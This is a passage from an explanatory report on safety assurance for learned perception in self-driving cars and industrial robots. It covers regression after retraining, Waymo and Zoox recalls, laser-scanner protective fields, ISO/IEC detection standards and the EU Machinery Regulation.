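In March 2026, NHTSA also began work on performance requirements for automated driving. American law requires such a standard to be practicable and stated in objective terms, with objective test procedures. A safety case alone probably could not satisfy this, because two competent assessors may disagree about whether its argument is convincing. The United States voted for the UN text, but its own standard may have to rely much more on defined tests. A manufacturer could then train its network on scenes resembling those tests.

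China began a pilot programme in November 2023 that admits individual models after an assessment of the manufacturer and tests of the vehicle, and in December 2025 it approved the first two cars that drive themselves under limited conditions. China's representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that the country's national regulation builds on the draft global text and adds more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Such detail could make decisions easier to compare between manufacturers, but the provisions would have to be revised whenever the technology develops beyond what they cover.

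## Retraining after vehicles are on the road

A manufacturer will soon want to change the software that an authority has approved. Cars meet situations that were missing from the training data, and developers correct the resulting errors by labelling new examples and retraining the network. The car then runs on new weights that the earlier tests did not cover.

### Why one correction changes other answers

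When a programmer adds a condition to the speed limiter, the new lines run only if that condition holds, and a colleague can read the code to see which cases stay the same. But a network processes every image with largely the same weights, so a training step that corrects its output for one image also changes its output for others.

A detector with only two weights is enough to show this. Suppose it measures how strongly an image suggests moving legs (a) and a narrow upright shape (b), and reports a person if

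score = w₁a + w₂b

is above 0.5. At first w₁ is 0.5 and w₂ is 0.6, and the car brakes for parking meters. The developers train the detector on a parking meter, which lowers each weight in proportion to its input. With a step size of 0.2, w₁ stays at 0.5 and w₂ falls to 0.4.

| | a | b | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking meter | 0 | 1.0 | 0.60 (ghost) | 0.40 (correct) |
| Woman in a long coat | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.59 (correct) | 0.41 (missed) |

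The developers did not intend to change how the network handles long coats. A real network has millions of weights and can usually separate the two cases if its training data contain both, so developers normally retrain on the old examples together with the new ones. Training on the new ones alone can erase much of what the network learned before, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Even retraining on the full dataset preserves performance only in situations that the dataset covers well. If training starts from new random weights, some answers change without any new data, as happened with D'Amour and colleagues' image classifiers.

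### Newly broken scenes

Suppose developers run the old and the new network on the same 10,000 test scenes. The old network is right in 9,500 and the new one in 9,600.

| | New network right | New network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old network right | 9,350 | 150 |
| Old network wrong | 250 | 250 |

The new network correctly handles 250 scenes that the old one got wrong, which are called positive flips. It also gets 150 scenes wrong that the old one got right, which are called negative flips. The negative flip rate is 150 ÷ 10,000, or 1.5 per cent. More than a third of the new network's 400 errors are ones the car did not make before the update.

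The overall improvement of 100 scenes is real, because if repairs and negative flips were equally likely, their numbers would typically differ by only about √400 = 20. The two accuracy figures alone do not determine the number of negative flips, which could be anywhere from 0 to 400. It would be 380 if the two networks' errors were independent.

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, argue that consistency between versions can matter as much in practice as the overall error rate. The two equally accurate classifiers that disagreed on 16 per cent of D'Amour and colleagues' standard images give an idea of how large the problem can be. Replacing one with the other would cause negative flips on up to 8 per cent. (The true figure is lower, because the 16 per cent includes images that both got wrong in different ways.)

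Safety also depends on where the flips occur. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 scenes show people in wheelchairs, and the old network detected them in 190. The new network detects them in 5 of the 10 scenes the old one missed, but misses them in 30 scenes where the old one detected them. The miss rate for wheelchair users rises from 5 to 17.5 per cent, while the overall error rate falls from 5 to 4 per cent.

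### Training for consistency

Developers can reduce negative flips by training the new network to imitate the old one, a technique called distillation. Ordinary distillation would also copy the old network's mistakes. Yan and colleagues' version, focal distillation, gives more weight to the examples that the old network got right. In simplified form:

loss = ordinary loss + λ × c × (difference between the new and old outputs)

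Here c is larger for those examples than for the others, and λ sets how much consistency counts.

Yan and colleagues also found that using an ensemble of several networks as the reference model reduces negative flips further, with no loss of accuracy. This is plausible because averaging removes some of the quirks that each network gets from its random starting values. However, a car needs about five times as much computing to run an ensemble of five networks as to run one.

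*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes a stricter formulation by Xie and colleagues, which requires the negative flip rate to be zero or below a fixed limit. In training, they replace this requirement with a distillation term. A model that meets the limit on the training images may still exceed it on the road.

Training for consistency can also prevent some of the repairs. If a larger λ cut the broken scenes in the example from 150 to 80 and the repaired ones from 250 to 170, the network would be right in 9,590 scenes instead of 9,600. A safety engineer might well accept ten more errors overall in exchange for 70 fewer new ones.

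Distillation can do harm when the labelling instructions have changed. If the manufacturer stops labelling scooter riders as pedestrians, the old network's output of "pedestrian" for those riders becomes wrong. Unless the developers relabel these images first, distillation will preserve the error they want to remove.

An update can also make a network more likely to fail when an image is altered, even if it still gets the original image right. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) treats this loss of robustness as a separate kind of regression. Ordinary test images would not reveal it, so developers also have to repeat the tests on images with added haze and altered pixels.

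### Checking an update

A regression set is a fixed collection of scenes on which every new version is tested, including scenes that caused earlier failures. Conventional software normally has to pass all its regression tests, but at the flip rate in the example, a new network would fail about 16 of 1,000 scenes that the old one passed. Developers therefore have to decide beforehand which failures block a release, such as any miss of a person in the car's path, and have people review the rest one by one.

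Developers can easily overestimate how many errors new training examples fixed. If they pick 100 scenes in which the old network missed a pedestrian, any retrained network will probably detect some of those pedestrians, because retraining changes which scenes a network gets wrong. Developers can check for this by training a second network in the same way but without the new examples. If that network detects the pedestrian in 20 of the 100 scenes, and the network trained with the new examples does so in 70, the new examples account for about 50 of the 70 repairs.

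The new network can also run silently beside the old one in cars on the road, receiving the same images but having no control. This adds situations that nobody selected, and it saves labelling, because

new miss rate = old miss rate + share newly missed − share newly detected

People only have to label the scenes where the old and new networks disagree. Suppose earlier tests showed that the old network misses fewer than 1 pedestrian in 1,000, and the new one then gets through 30,000 encounters with pedestrians without missing anyone the old one detected. By the 3 ÷ p rule, the new network misses fewer than about 1 in 10,000 pedestrians that the old one would have detected, so its total miss rate is below about 1.1 in 1,000. Each of the two results holds with 95 per cent confidence, so the conclusion holds with at least 90 per cent. This calculation holds only if the earlier result still applies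 to the streets where the cars now drive. Silent running also cannot show how other drivers would have reacted if the new software had braked, so it suits perception better than planning.

In a staged release, the manufacturer first installs the new software in a small part of the fleet. This limits the damage from a bad update, but so few cars may take months to encounter a rare situation.

Some of the earlier evidence remains useful after retraining:

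| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Still valid if the car's task and operating conditions are the same |
| Checks of the old training images | Still valid if the labelling instructions have not changed; the new images need the same checks |
| Test recordings | Reusable if they stayed out of training, though repeated use weakens them |
| Test results and proofs for the network | Developers have to repeat them for the new weights |
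| Reviews of the surrounding code | Still valid if the code has not changed |
| Correlation with the backup sensor | Developers have to measure it again |

The last row is easy to forget. A retrained camera network may miss no more pedestrians than before but miss different ones. If the lidar also misses those pedestrians, the car as a whole has become less safe.

### Recalls of Waymo and Zoox vehicles

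US recall filings show how companies have handled such corrections. A company that finds a safety defect has to notify NHTSA, even if it owns all the cars and has already updated them. In the four filings below, Waymo and Zoox reported that 100 per cent of the vehicles had the defect. They left the form's field for the cause empty, so any explanation has to come from the other fields.

| Recall | Vehicles | Events in the filing | Part of the system at fault, according to the filing |
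|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, school buses (December 2025) | 3,067 | 12 citations, no collisions | Prediction of other road users' behaviour, and the decision based on it |
| Waymo, flooded roads (May 2026) | 3,791 | 1 | Not stated; the car had detected the water |
| Waymo, freeway construction zones (June 2026) | 3,871 | 13 | Wrong priorities "and/or" failure to recognise the zone |
| Zoox, heavy smoke (July 2026) | 105 | 1, no injuries | Software "may not detect and respond"; no reason given |

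None of the four filings mentions training data as a cause.

The school-bus defect was itself a regression. Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its cars have features to stop them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. These features had not caused the problem before a release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend. After that release, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as obstructing it, and the car drove on while the bus's red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo does not state whether the new prediction method is a trained network.

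The flooded-road recall followed an event on 20 April 2026. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo reports that an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected possibly impassable water, slowed down and kept going. That day, as an interim remedy, the company restricted where and in what weather its cars could drive, partly by changing their maps. Waymo does not blame the maps for the event. It was still working on a final remedy when it filed the report on 6 May.

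In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes two groups of events in construction zones. On two days in April, six cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo says the cars in the second group may have failed to recognise the zone, given priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. It restricted freeway driving and then installed new software in all its driverless cars by 29 June. The update improves recognition of construction zones, gives them higher priority, and slows the car if it may be in one.

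The problem returned in November. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that three Waymo cars entered a closed section of US Route 101, and that California barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November 2026. The state wants evidence that Waymo's corrections work before it lifts the ban. Waymo said the freeway encounters involved no collisions or injuries, and it also stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that on 19 November the company filed another recall for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where an officer directs traffic. Waymo was still working on the freeway remedy.

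Zoox, which runs robotaxis of its own design, reports in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) that an empty car drove into heavy smoke at a fire scene on 20 June 2026, braked hard and stopped. The company first tightened its measures for keeping cars away from active fires, then released new software on 15 July. NHTSA's letter to the company, *ADS Software May Fail to Detect and Respond to Heavy Smoke* (2026), describes the defect as a possible failure to detect the smoke, which points to perception, but neither document explains why detection might fail. Zoox was more specific a year earlier in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), where it described how a car that was stopped or barely moving could lose track of a person lying right beside it and then drive off.

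### Did the school-bus fix work?

Waymo found the first known case through its own monitoring on 22 September 2025, about a week after the August release had reached most of the fleet. Its engineers identified the fault in October. The company then validated a correction and installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, says in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025) that the updates raised performance "to a level better than human drivers".

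A few weeks of driving could not have confirmed a large improvement. The 12 citations in Waymo's filing fell between 25 September and 14 November, about 1.7 a week. At that rate, there would have been five or six more in the 23 days between the end of the installation and the recall filing. Even if there had been none, this would have supported a reduction of only about 45 per cent. Showing a reduction of 90 per cent takes about 18 weeks without a citation, or half a school year. A staged release would also have provided little evidence. If 5 per cent of the fleet had run the August software for four weeks, the chance of even one citation would have been about 29 per cent.

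Reports of violations continued after the fix. Austin's school district reported a 20th citation by 1 December, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*. School Bus Fleet reports that the district had also complained of five violations after a reassuring letter from Waymo dated 5 November. However, the software installation ran until 17 November, so some of those cars may still have had the old version.

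The December filing describes a car that moves on because its software treats it as being in the way, but a car can also pass a school bus for a different reason. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes a Waymo car in Austin that stopped for a bus on 12 January. Its software sent a query to a remote assistant about whether the vehicle ahead was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Cars could pass a test designed for the December fault and still drive past school buses, so a manufacturer also has to count all such violations, whatever their cause.

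Counting them requires a source independent of the car. In the January case, the assistant's answer would have made the car's log look normal, but the bus had cameras that film passing vehicles. NHTSA opened its first investigation in October 2025 because of media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the recall remedy was adequate. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, the agency found that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. NHTSA has not yet determined whether the remedy was adequate or what caused the later incidents. Koopman had already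 concluded, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, that the recall did not fully solve the problem.

Both statements can be true, and neither shows how well the November 2025 update worked. Suppose there were 10 incidents in the nine weeks before the fix was complete and 20 in the 36 school weeks after it. Most incidents would then have come after the fix, even though the weekly rate fell from about 1.1 to 0.6. In that case, the update would have helped but not eliminated the violations. The actual numbers are not public because NHTSA marks the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

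Waymo's period without citations covers roughly 24 school weeks. At the old rate, its cars would have received about 40 citations in that time. If the company's count is complete and the school districts kept recording violations as before, this is good evidence that the cars now behave much better around school buses. It is weaker evidence that the November 2025 update caused the improvement, because citations continued after that update and Waymo has made further improvements since.

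The comparison with human drivers is also hard to check. Austin's school district has reported thousands of violations in a school year, and School Bus Fleet notes that human drivers committed the vast majority. In the January case, five other vehicles passed the same bus. But Austin has far more human drivers than robotaxis, so a fair comparison requires knowing how many stopped school buses each group encountered.

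## Learned perception in mobile robots

Driverless trucks carried goods among factory workers long before neural networks could recognise a person. A laser scanner stops the truck for any object in its way. Manufacturers now want robots that can tell a worker from a pallet. This brings learned perception into a field whose safety standards were mostly written for simpler sensors.

### The protective field

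A safety laser scanner sends out pulses of light and measures how long each one takes to return. A delay of 20 nanoseconds means the object is three metres away. A rotating mirror sweeps the beam, so the scanner measures distances in a flat plane, usually at leg height. Engineers define a protective field in this plane ahead of the truck. If anything enters the field, the truck stops. A larger warning field can make it slow down first.

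Before such scanners, trucks had a contact sensor on the front, called a bump strip, and had to drive slowly enough to stop safely after touching someone. *The perfect size of the protective field on an industrial autonomous vehicle* (2021), an article by the scanner manufacturer SICK, credits the scanner with making much higher speeds possible.

The protective field has to be longer than the distance the truck needs to stop. A SICK manual hosted by ManualsHive adds up the travel during the scanner's and the truck's response times, the braking distance and several supplements. Suppose the scanner responds in 0.08 seconds and the truck's control system in 0.1 seconds, and the truck brakes at 1.5 m/s²:

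| | At 2 m/s | At 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Travel during the scanner's response | 0.16 m | 0.08 m |
| Travel during the control system's response | 0.20 m | 0.10 m |
| Braking distance | 1.33 m | 0.33 m |
| General supplement | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| Supplement for worn brakes (10 per cent) | 0.13 m | 0.03 m |
| Length of the protective field | 1.9 m | 0.6 m |

The truck switches to a shorter scanner protective field when it slows down, so it can drive closer to shelves and other trucks. By default, the scanner reports an object only after detecting it in two successive revolutions. In a dusty hall, engineers can require more revolutions to prevent needless stops. If a revolution takes 0.04 seconds, each additional one lengthens the required field by 8 centimetres at 2 m/s.

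This calculation leaves out the person's movement. SICK assumes that people recognise the danger and stand still. Someone who walks towards the truck at 1.6 m/s would meet it about 0.6 seconds after entering the field, while the truck is still moving at 1.4 m/s.

### What a flat field cannot do

The scanner does not detect objects above or below its plane. A truck's mast can hit a load that juts out from a shelf, and a worker leaning over a low table may have his head in the truck's path while his legs are outside the scanner's field. Outdoors, rain, snow and fog also reflect the laser pulses. The established standards for such sensors mainly describe indoor industrial use and the detection of adults' body parts, according to IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2019).

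A scanner also cannot tell a person from a pallet, so the truck stops for either one in the aisle. When the truck has to pick up a pallet, its control system must shrink the scanner's protective field or switch off part of it.

A trained network can help without taking over the safety function. It might, for example, make the truck slow down ten metres before a person but only three metres before a pallet. If the network misses somebody, the scanner still stops the truck, as in the monitor/actuator pairs described earlier. The network becomes part of the safety function once the manufacturer designs the truck to shorten the scanner's protective field when the network classifies an object as a pallet.

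### Performance levels and recognition errors

ISO 13849, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine control systems, grades safety functions by performance level, from a (lowest) to e (highest). Level d corresponds to between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, or one every 1 to 10 million hours. ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, generally requires this level for detecting people. SICK notes that the usual safety laser scanners can reach level d but not level e.

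Suppose a network replaces the scanner and misses 1 person in 1,000. If the truck meets ten people an hour, the network misses

10 × 10⁻³ = 10⁻² people per hour

or one every 100 hours. This is ten thousand times the upper limit of level d.

However, the two figures count different events. Level d's limit applies to failures of the control system's parts, such as a relay that sticks or a memory cell that fails. Engineers calculate the rate of these failures from the parts' average time to a dangerous failure, the share of failures that self-tests detect, and causes that can disable both channels at once. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026) gives a more precise method. None of the inputs to this calculation measures how well a network recognises people.

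A manufacturer could run the network on two processors that constantly compare their results, and calculate a hardware failure rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is within the range of level d. But if the network fails to detect a crouching worker, both processors calculate the same wrong answer, so the comparison reveals no error. The truck could then run the worker over even though the hardware certificate is correct.

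Laser scanners have the same gap in principle, because a performance level does not show whether dark trousers reflect enough light to be detected. A separate product standard closes this gap by prescribing detection tests, which work because a scanner's detection depends mainly on a few measurable properties, such as an object's size and reflectivity. Nobody can make a similar list of the properties that lead a trained network to recognise a person.

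### Standards for detection capability

IEC TS 62998-1 (2019) addresses this gap for sensors that protect people. It defines detection capability as the ability to detect within the manufacturer's specified limits of use. A manufacturer might specify standing adults up to eight metres away in a lit hall. A worker lying on the floor would then be outside those limits, so the truck's risk assessment would have to cover him in another way.

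Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, propose applying the document's formula to trained networks:

P > 1 − L/D

Here P is the required probability of a correct output, L is the permitted number of dangerous failures per hour, and D is how often per hour the machine needs the safety function. They also reproduce the document's minimum values for its performance classes. The values appear to come from the limits of the ISO 13849 levels with the same letters:

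| Class | Permitted error per demand | Upper limit of the level, per hour | Demands this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.4 × 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ | 1 a day |
| B | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | 1 an hour |
| C | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 an hour |
| D | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ | 4 an hour |
| E | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁷ | 4 an hour |

If a truck encounters ten people an hour, the network may miss at most 1 person in 10 million to stay within the limit of level d. Demonstrating this takes about 30 million encounters without a miss, according to the formula for failure-free tests. One truck would need 3 million hours, but 1,000 trucks running day and night would need about four months.

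The trucks could keep their scanners while the network ran silently. Someone would still have to label many of the recordings, because the scanner cannot distinguish people from other objects. Retraining the network would restart the count. Morikawa and Matsubara make a similar point about "proven in use" arguments, which require a long record of operation with unchanged software.

The paper's own example is a network that measures distance, with normally distributed errors. If the standard deviation is 5 centimetres, class D requires a safety margin of about 26 centimetres. The method's weakness is that it assumes a normal distribution. If the network overlooks a worker and measures the distance to the wall behind him, it is wrong by several metres. An error that large is practically impossible under a normal distribution with such a small standard deviation.

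IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2023), published as IEC TS 62998-3, covers machine learning directly. It distinguishes between algorithms that engineers derive from requirements and algorithms based on training data. It requires manufacturers to use training data of sufficient quality, verify how the data influence detection capability, and check that their tests represent the intended use. It does not specify how many images are enough or how to measure the data's influence.

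It is more lenient towards learned algorithms in one respect, because they may follow general standards for systems and software engineering instead of the functional safety standards that conventional algorithms must follow. This is understandable, since many functional safety methods do not suit neural networks, but it makes the checks of data and detection more important.

Both documents are technical specifications, which have less standing than full standards. IEC's *Varnost strojev* (2026), a draft published under a Slovenian title, would turn the 2019 document into an International Standard. Voting closed on 1 May 2026, and the European version is due in September 2027. The main changes concern radiation from sensors, cybersecurity and simulation models, and none is specifically about machine learning. Another specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to cover functional safety and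 AI more generally, but it was still under development in April 2026.

### A detector that missed one person in four

In *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues (2026) show how difficult these requirements are to meet. At the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich, they built a prototype for a hall where workers and driverless trucks move around a fixed robot arm. The arm should stop for people but keep working when a truck passes. Three ceiling cameras cover the area, and a trained network detects people and trucks. A conventional motion-detection program serves as a backup.

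For development, they borrowed the lifecycle from ISO/PAS 8800, although that document covers only road vehicles. They aimed for level b, which allows fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. Their test set had 2,520 images with 7,532 labelled people, including many difficult cases, and the network missed 1,897 of them, or 25.2 per cent. They then calculated how many consecutive images would have to fail together:

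0.252ⁿ < 10⁻⁵, so n ≥ 9

If the misses were independent, combining nine images would therefore be enough.

The calculation compares a probability per group of nine images with a limit per hour. If ten people an hour approach the arm, the network needs eleven images per person, and more if people approach more often. At ten images a second, nine images take 0.9 seconds, during which a worker walking at 1.6 m/s covers 1.4 metres.

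Independence is the more serious problem. Kurzidem and colleagues state this condition, but their own results contradict it. The network had trouble with a person bending down to tie a shoe and with one half hidden by a box he was carrying. Such a person looks much the same in the ninth image as in the first, so the network's errors on those images are not independent.

The motion detector can catch some of these people because it does not depend on their appearance. But it also reacts to passing trucks, so letting it stop the arm by itself would bring back the needless stops that the network was meant to prevent. Both programs may miss an unconscious worker lying still.

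Setting a limit per encounter from the start would be clearer. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) does this for an aircraft that has to recognise a particular airport sign while taxiing. Based on a safety analysis of the whole system, the aircraft may miss the sign in fewer than 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. The paper derives requirements for single images from this limit, much as Hawkins does for stop signs.

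### Certified sensors and trained detectors

Some recent products can protect a whole space instead of a flat plane, but the certified ones mostly measure distances and do not recognise people. Trade reports on such products include Drives & Controls' *First 3D ToF camera opens up a new dimension in safety*, Vision Systems Design's *Sensory Robotics Launches UL-Certified 3D Virtual Robot Safety System* (2026), and reports in All About Industries and Rocking Robots. Motec's *Person detection camera with integrated AI functionality* and material from NVIDIA describe trained or AI-based detection.

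| Product or project | What it detects | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Sonair ADAR, a sensor for mobile robots | Distances, with ultrasound | Level d, certificate from the testing body exida |
| SICK safeVisionary2, a camera for mobile and fixed machines | Distances, with light | Level c |
| Sensory Robotics SR-1, for fixed industrial robots | Distances, with light | Certified by the testing company UL |
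| MR-1, an industrial robot | Objects, by their distance | Safety functions certified to level d |
| NVIDIA's concept for loading trailers with driverless forklifts | People, with cameras mounted around the loading area | Concept inspected by TÜV Rheinland |
| Fraunhofer prototype | People, with a trained network | Missed its target for level b |
| Motec camera for industrial trucks | People, with a trained network | Driver assistance |

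In NVIDIA's concept, the forklifts drive at full speed while the loading area is empty and switch to safety functions as soon as somebody enters. The detector therefore seems to be part of the safety function. But TÜV Rheinland inspected only the concept, so a manufacturer that builds the system would still have to show how often its cameras miss a worker between stacked boxes.

Motec's camera makes a smaller claim. The driver remains responsible for stopping the truck, so a miss removes only an additional warning.

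Advertising can obscure these differences. Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT* says that the institute's project "reliably detects people", but in the published test of the prototype, which apparently came from that project, the network missed a quarter of the people. The test images were deliberately difficult, so the miss rate in ordinary operation is probably lower, but nobody has published that rate.

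### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Regulation 2023/1230 on machinery replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. IBF Solutions explains that the EU corrected this date in July 2023 because it had miscounted several deadlines by six days.

Manufacturers can assess the conformity of most machines themselves. The regulation requires assessment by an independent body for six categories, according to a summary by the European Parliament. One is safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". A person detector that kept adjusting its weights while a truck was working would clearly fall into this category.

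Most detectors do not keep learning after delivery, because the manufacturer freezes the weights beforehand. Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that the rule also covers frozen networks, because their behaviour evolved during training and takes effect in operation. It therefore expects most machine learning in safety functions to need the stricter assessment.

The ordinary meaning of "self-evolving" favours the opposite view, since a frozen network always gives the same answer to the same image. If evolution during training were enough, probably every learned safety component would be "self-evolving", and the legislator could simply have written "machine learning". The argument for Intertek's reading is that the main danger is a network failing in ways nobody foresaw, which can happen whether or not its weights still change. Testing companies such as Intertek earn money from these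 assessments, so a court or the European Commission would be a better authority.

The dispute may matter less at first, because the regulation has a second list that includes protective devices that detect people. Manufacturers can assess these devices themselves only if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. As long as no such standard covers trained person detection, a frozen detector sold as a protective device needs an independent assessment under either reading. The dispute will matter more if the EU recognises a suitable standard.

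The regulation defines "substantial modification" and requires those who modify machinery to assess the risk, according to a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025). A warehouse operator that retrains a truck's network on images of its own staff after delivery might therefore take on some of the manufacturer's duties.

### Robots in public spaces

An employer can train everyone who works near the robots in a factory, but robots in a shopping centre or on a pavement encounter children, people with dogs and people who have never seen a robot. IEC notes that sensors used in public may also have to detect wheelchairs, walking sticks and infusion stands, and its 2019 document includes tables of children's body sizes.

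Several standards cover this field. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, while ISO 3691-4 leaves the additional hazards of public areas to other standards, in particular ISO 13482, which was written for personal care robots such as mobile servants. None of these standards clearly covers delivery robots on pavements, which are often also subject to local traffic rules.

In July 2016, a security robot weighing about 140 kilograms knocked down a 16-month-old boy at a shopping centre in Palo Alto, California. His parents said it also ran over his foot. The manufacturer, Knightscope, said that the robot had swerved to avoid the boy but that he had then run backwards into it. By that account, the collision happened even though the robot had detected the boy. The calculation for factory trucks assumes that a person will recognise the danger and stand still, which a toddler does not do.

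Public spaces also bring more encounters. A robot that meets 600 people an hour and misses 1 in 1,000 will miss one person every 100 minutes on average. Most of these people would not have been in its way, so developers should count the encounters in which the robot has to react.

*Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (2025) models human behaviour around a robot that treats plants with ultraviolet light, which can injure people nearby. The robot is surrounded by green, yellow and red zones. The model distinguishes people by their awareness. In the model, cautious people often turn back, but people who are curious and unaware of the risk always continue to the red zone. One scenario assumes that the robot detects a person with probability 0.99 in both the green and yellow zones.

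If the two detections were independent, a curious person would reach the red zone unnoticed once in 10,000 approaches. If the robot misses the same people in both zones, for example because tall plants hide them, this happens once in 100 approaches. The detection rate is an assumption of the model, so developers would have to measure it among real plants before relying on the result.

Humanoid robots have an additional problem, because stopping may not be safe. A driverless truck comes to rest when its brakes engage, but a two-legged robot can fall on somebody when it loses power. ISO has therefore begun work on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must actively balance. The MR-1's manufacturer sees the robot's certificate as a foundation for humanoids, but a certificate for an industrial robot arm does not cover the risk of falling.

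### Data from one building

Robot developers usually have far less data than car manufacturers. NVIDIA's team could choose from millions of road images, while the Fraunhofer researchers tested their detector on a few thousand images from one laboratory hall. A fleet of cars can record millions of strangers on public roads, but a company may not want to share pictures of the staff and goods in its warehouse.

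Conditions vary less inside one building than on the road. The lighting is fairly constant, there is no snow, and an employer can require everyone to wear a bright vest. A network for a single warehouse can therefore work with fewer training images, and testers can record in that warehouse.

Differences between buildings are harder to cover. If everybody in the training images wears an orange vest, the network can learn to rely on the vest to detect people and may miss a visitor in a dark suit. At the next customer's site, workers may wear blue overalls, the shelves may be higher, or the cameras may be at a different angle.

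The number of buildings in the test therefore matters as well as the number of people. Suppose a detector works badly in 5 per cent of warehouses. A test in 20 randomly chosen warehouses has a 36 per cent chance of including none of these, however many workers it records in each. Testers need 59 warehouses for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. A manufacturer with only a few customers cannot run such a test. It can instead test the detector in each new building before the robots start work, and keep the laser scanner active until the results are good enough.
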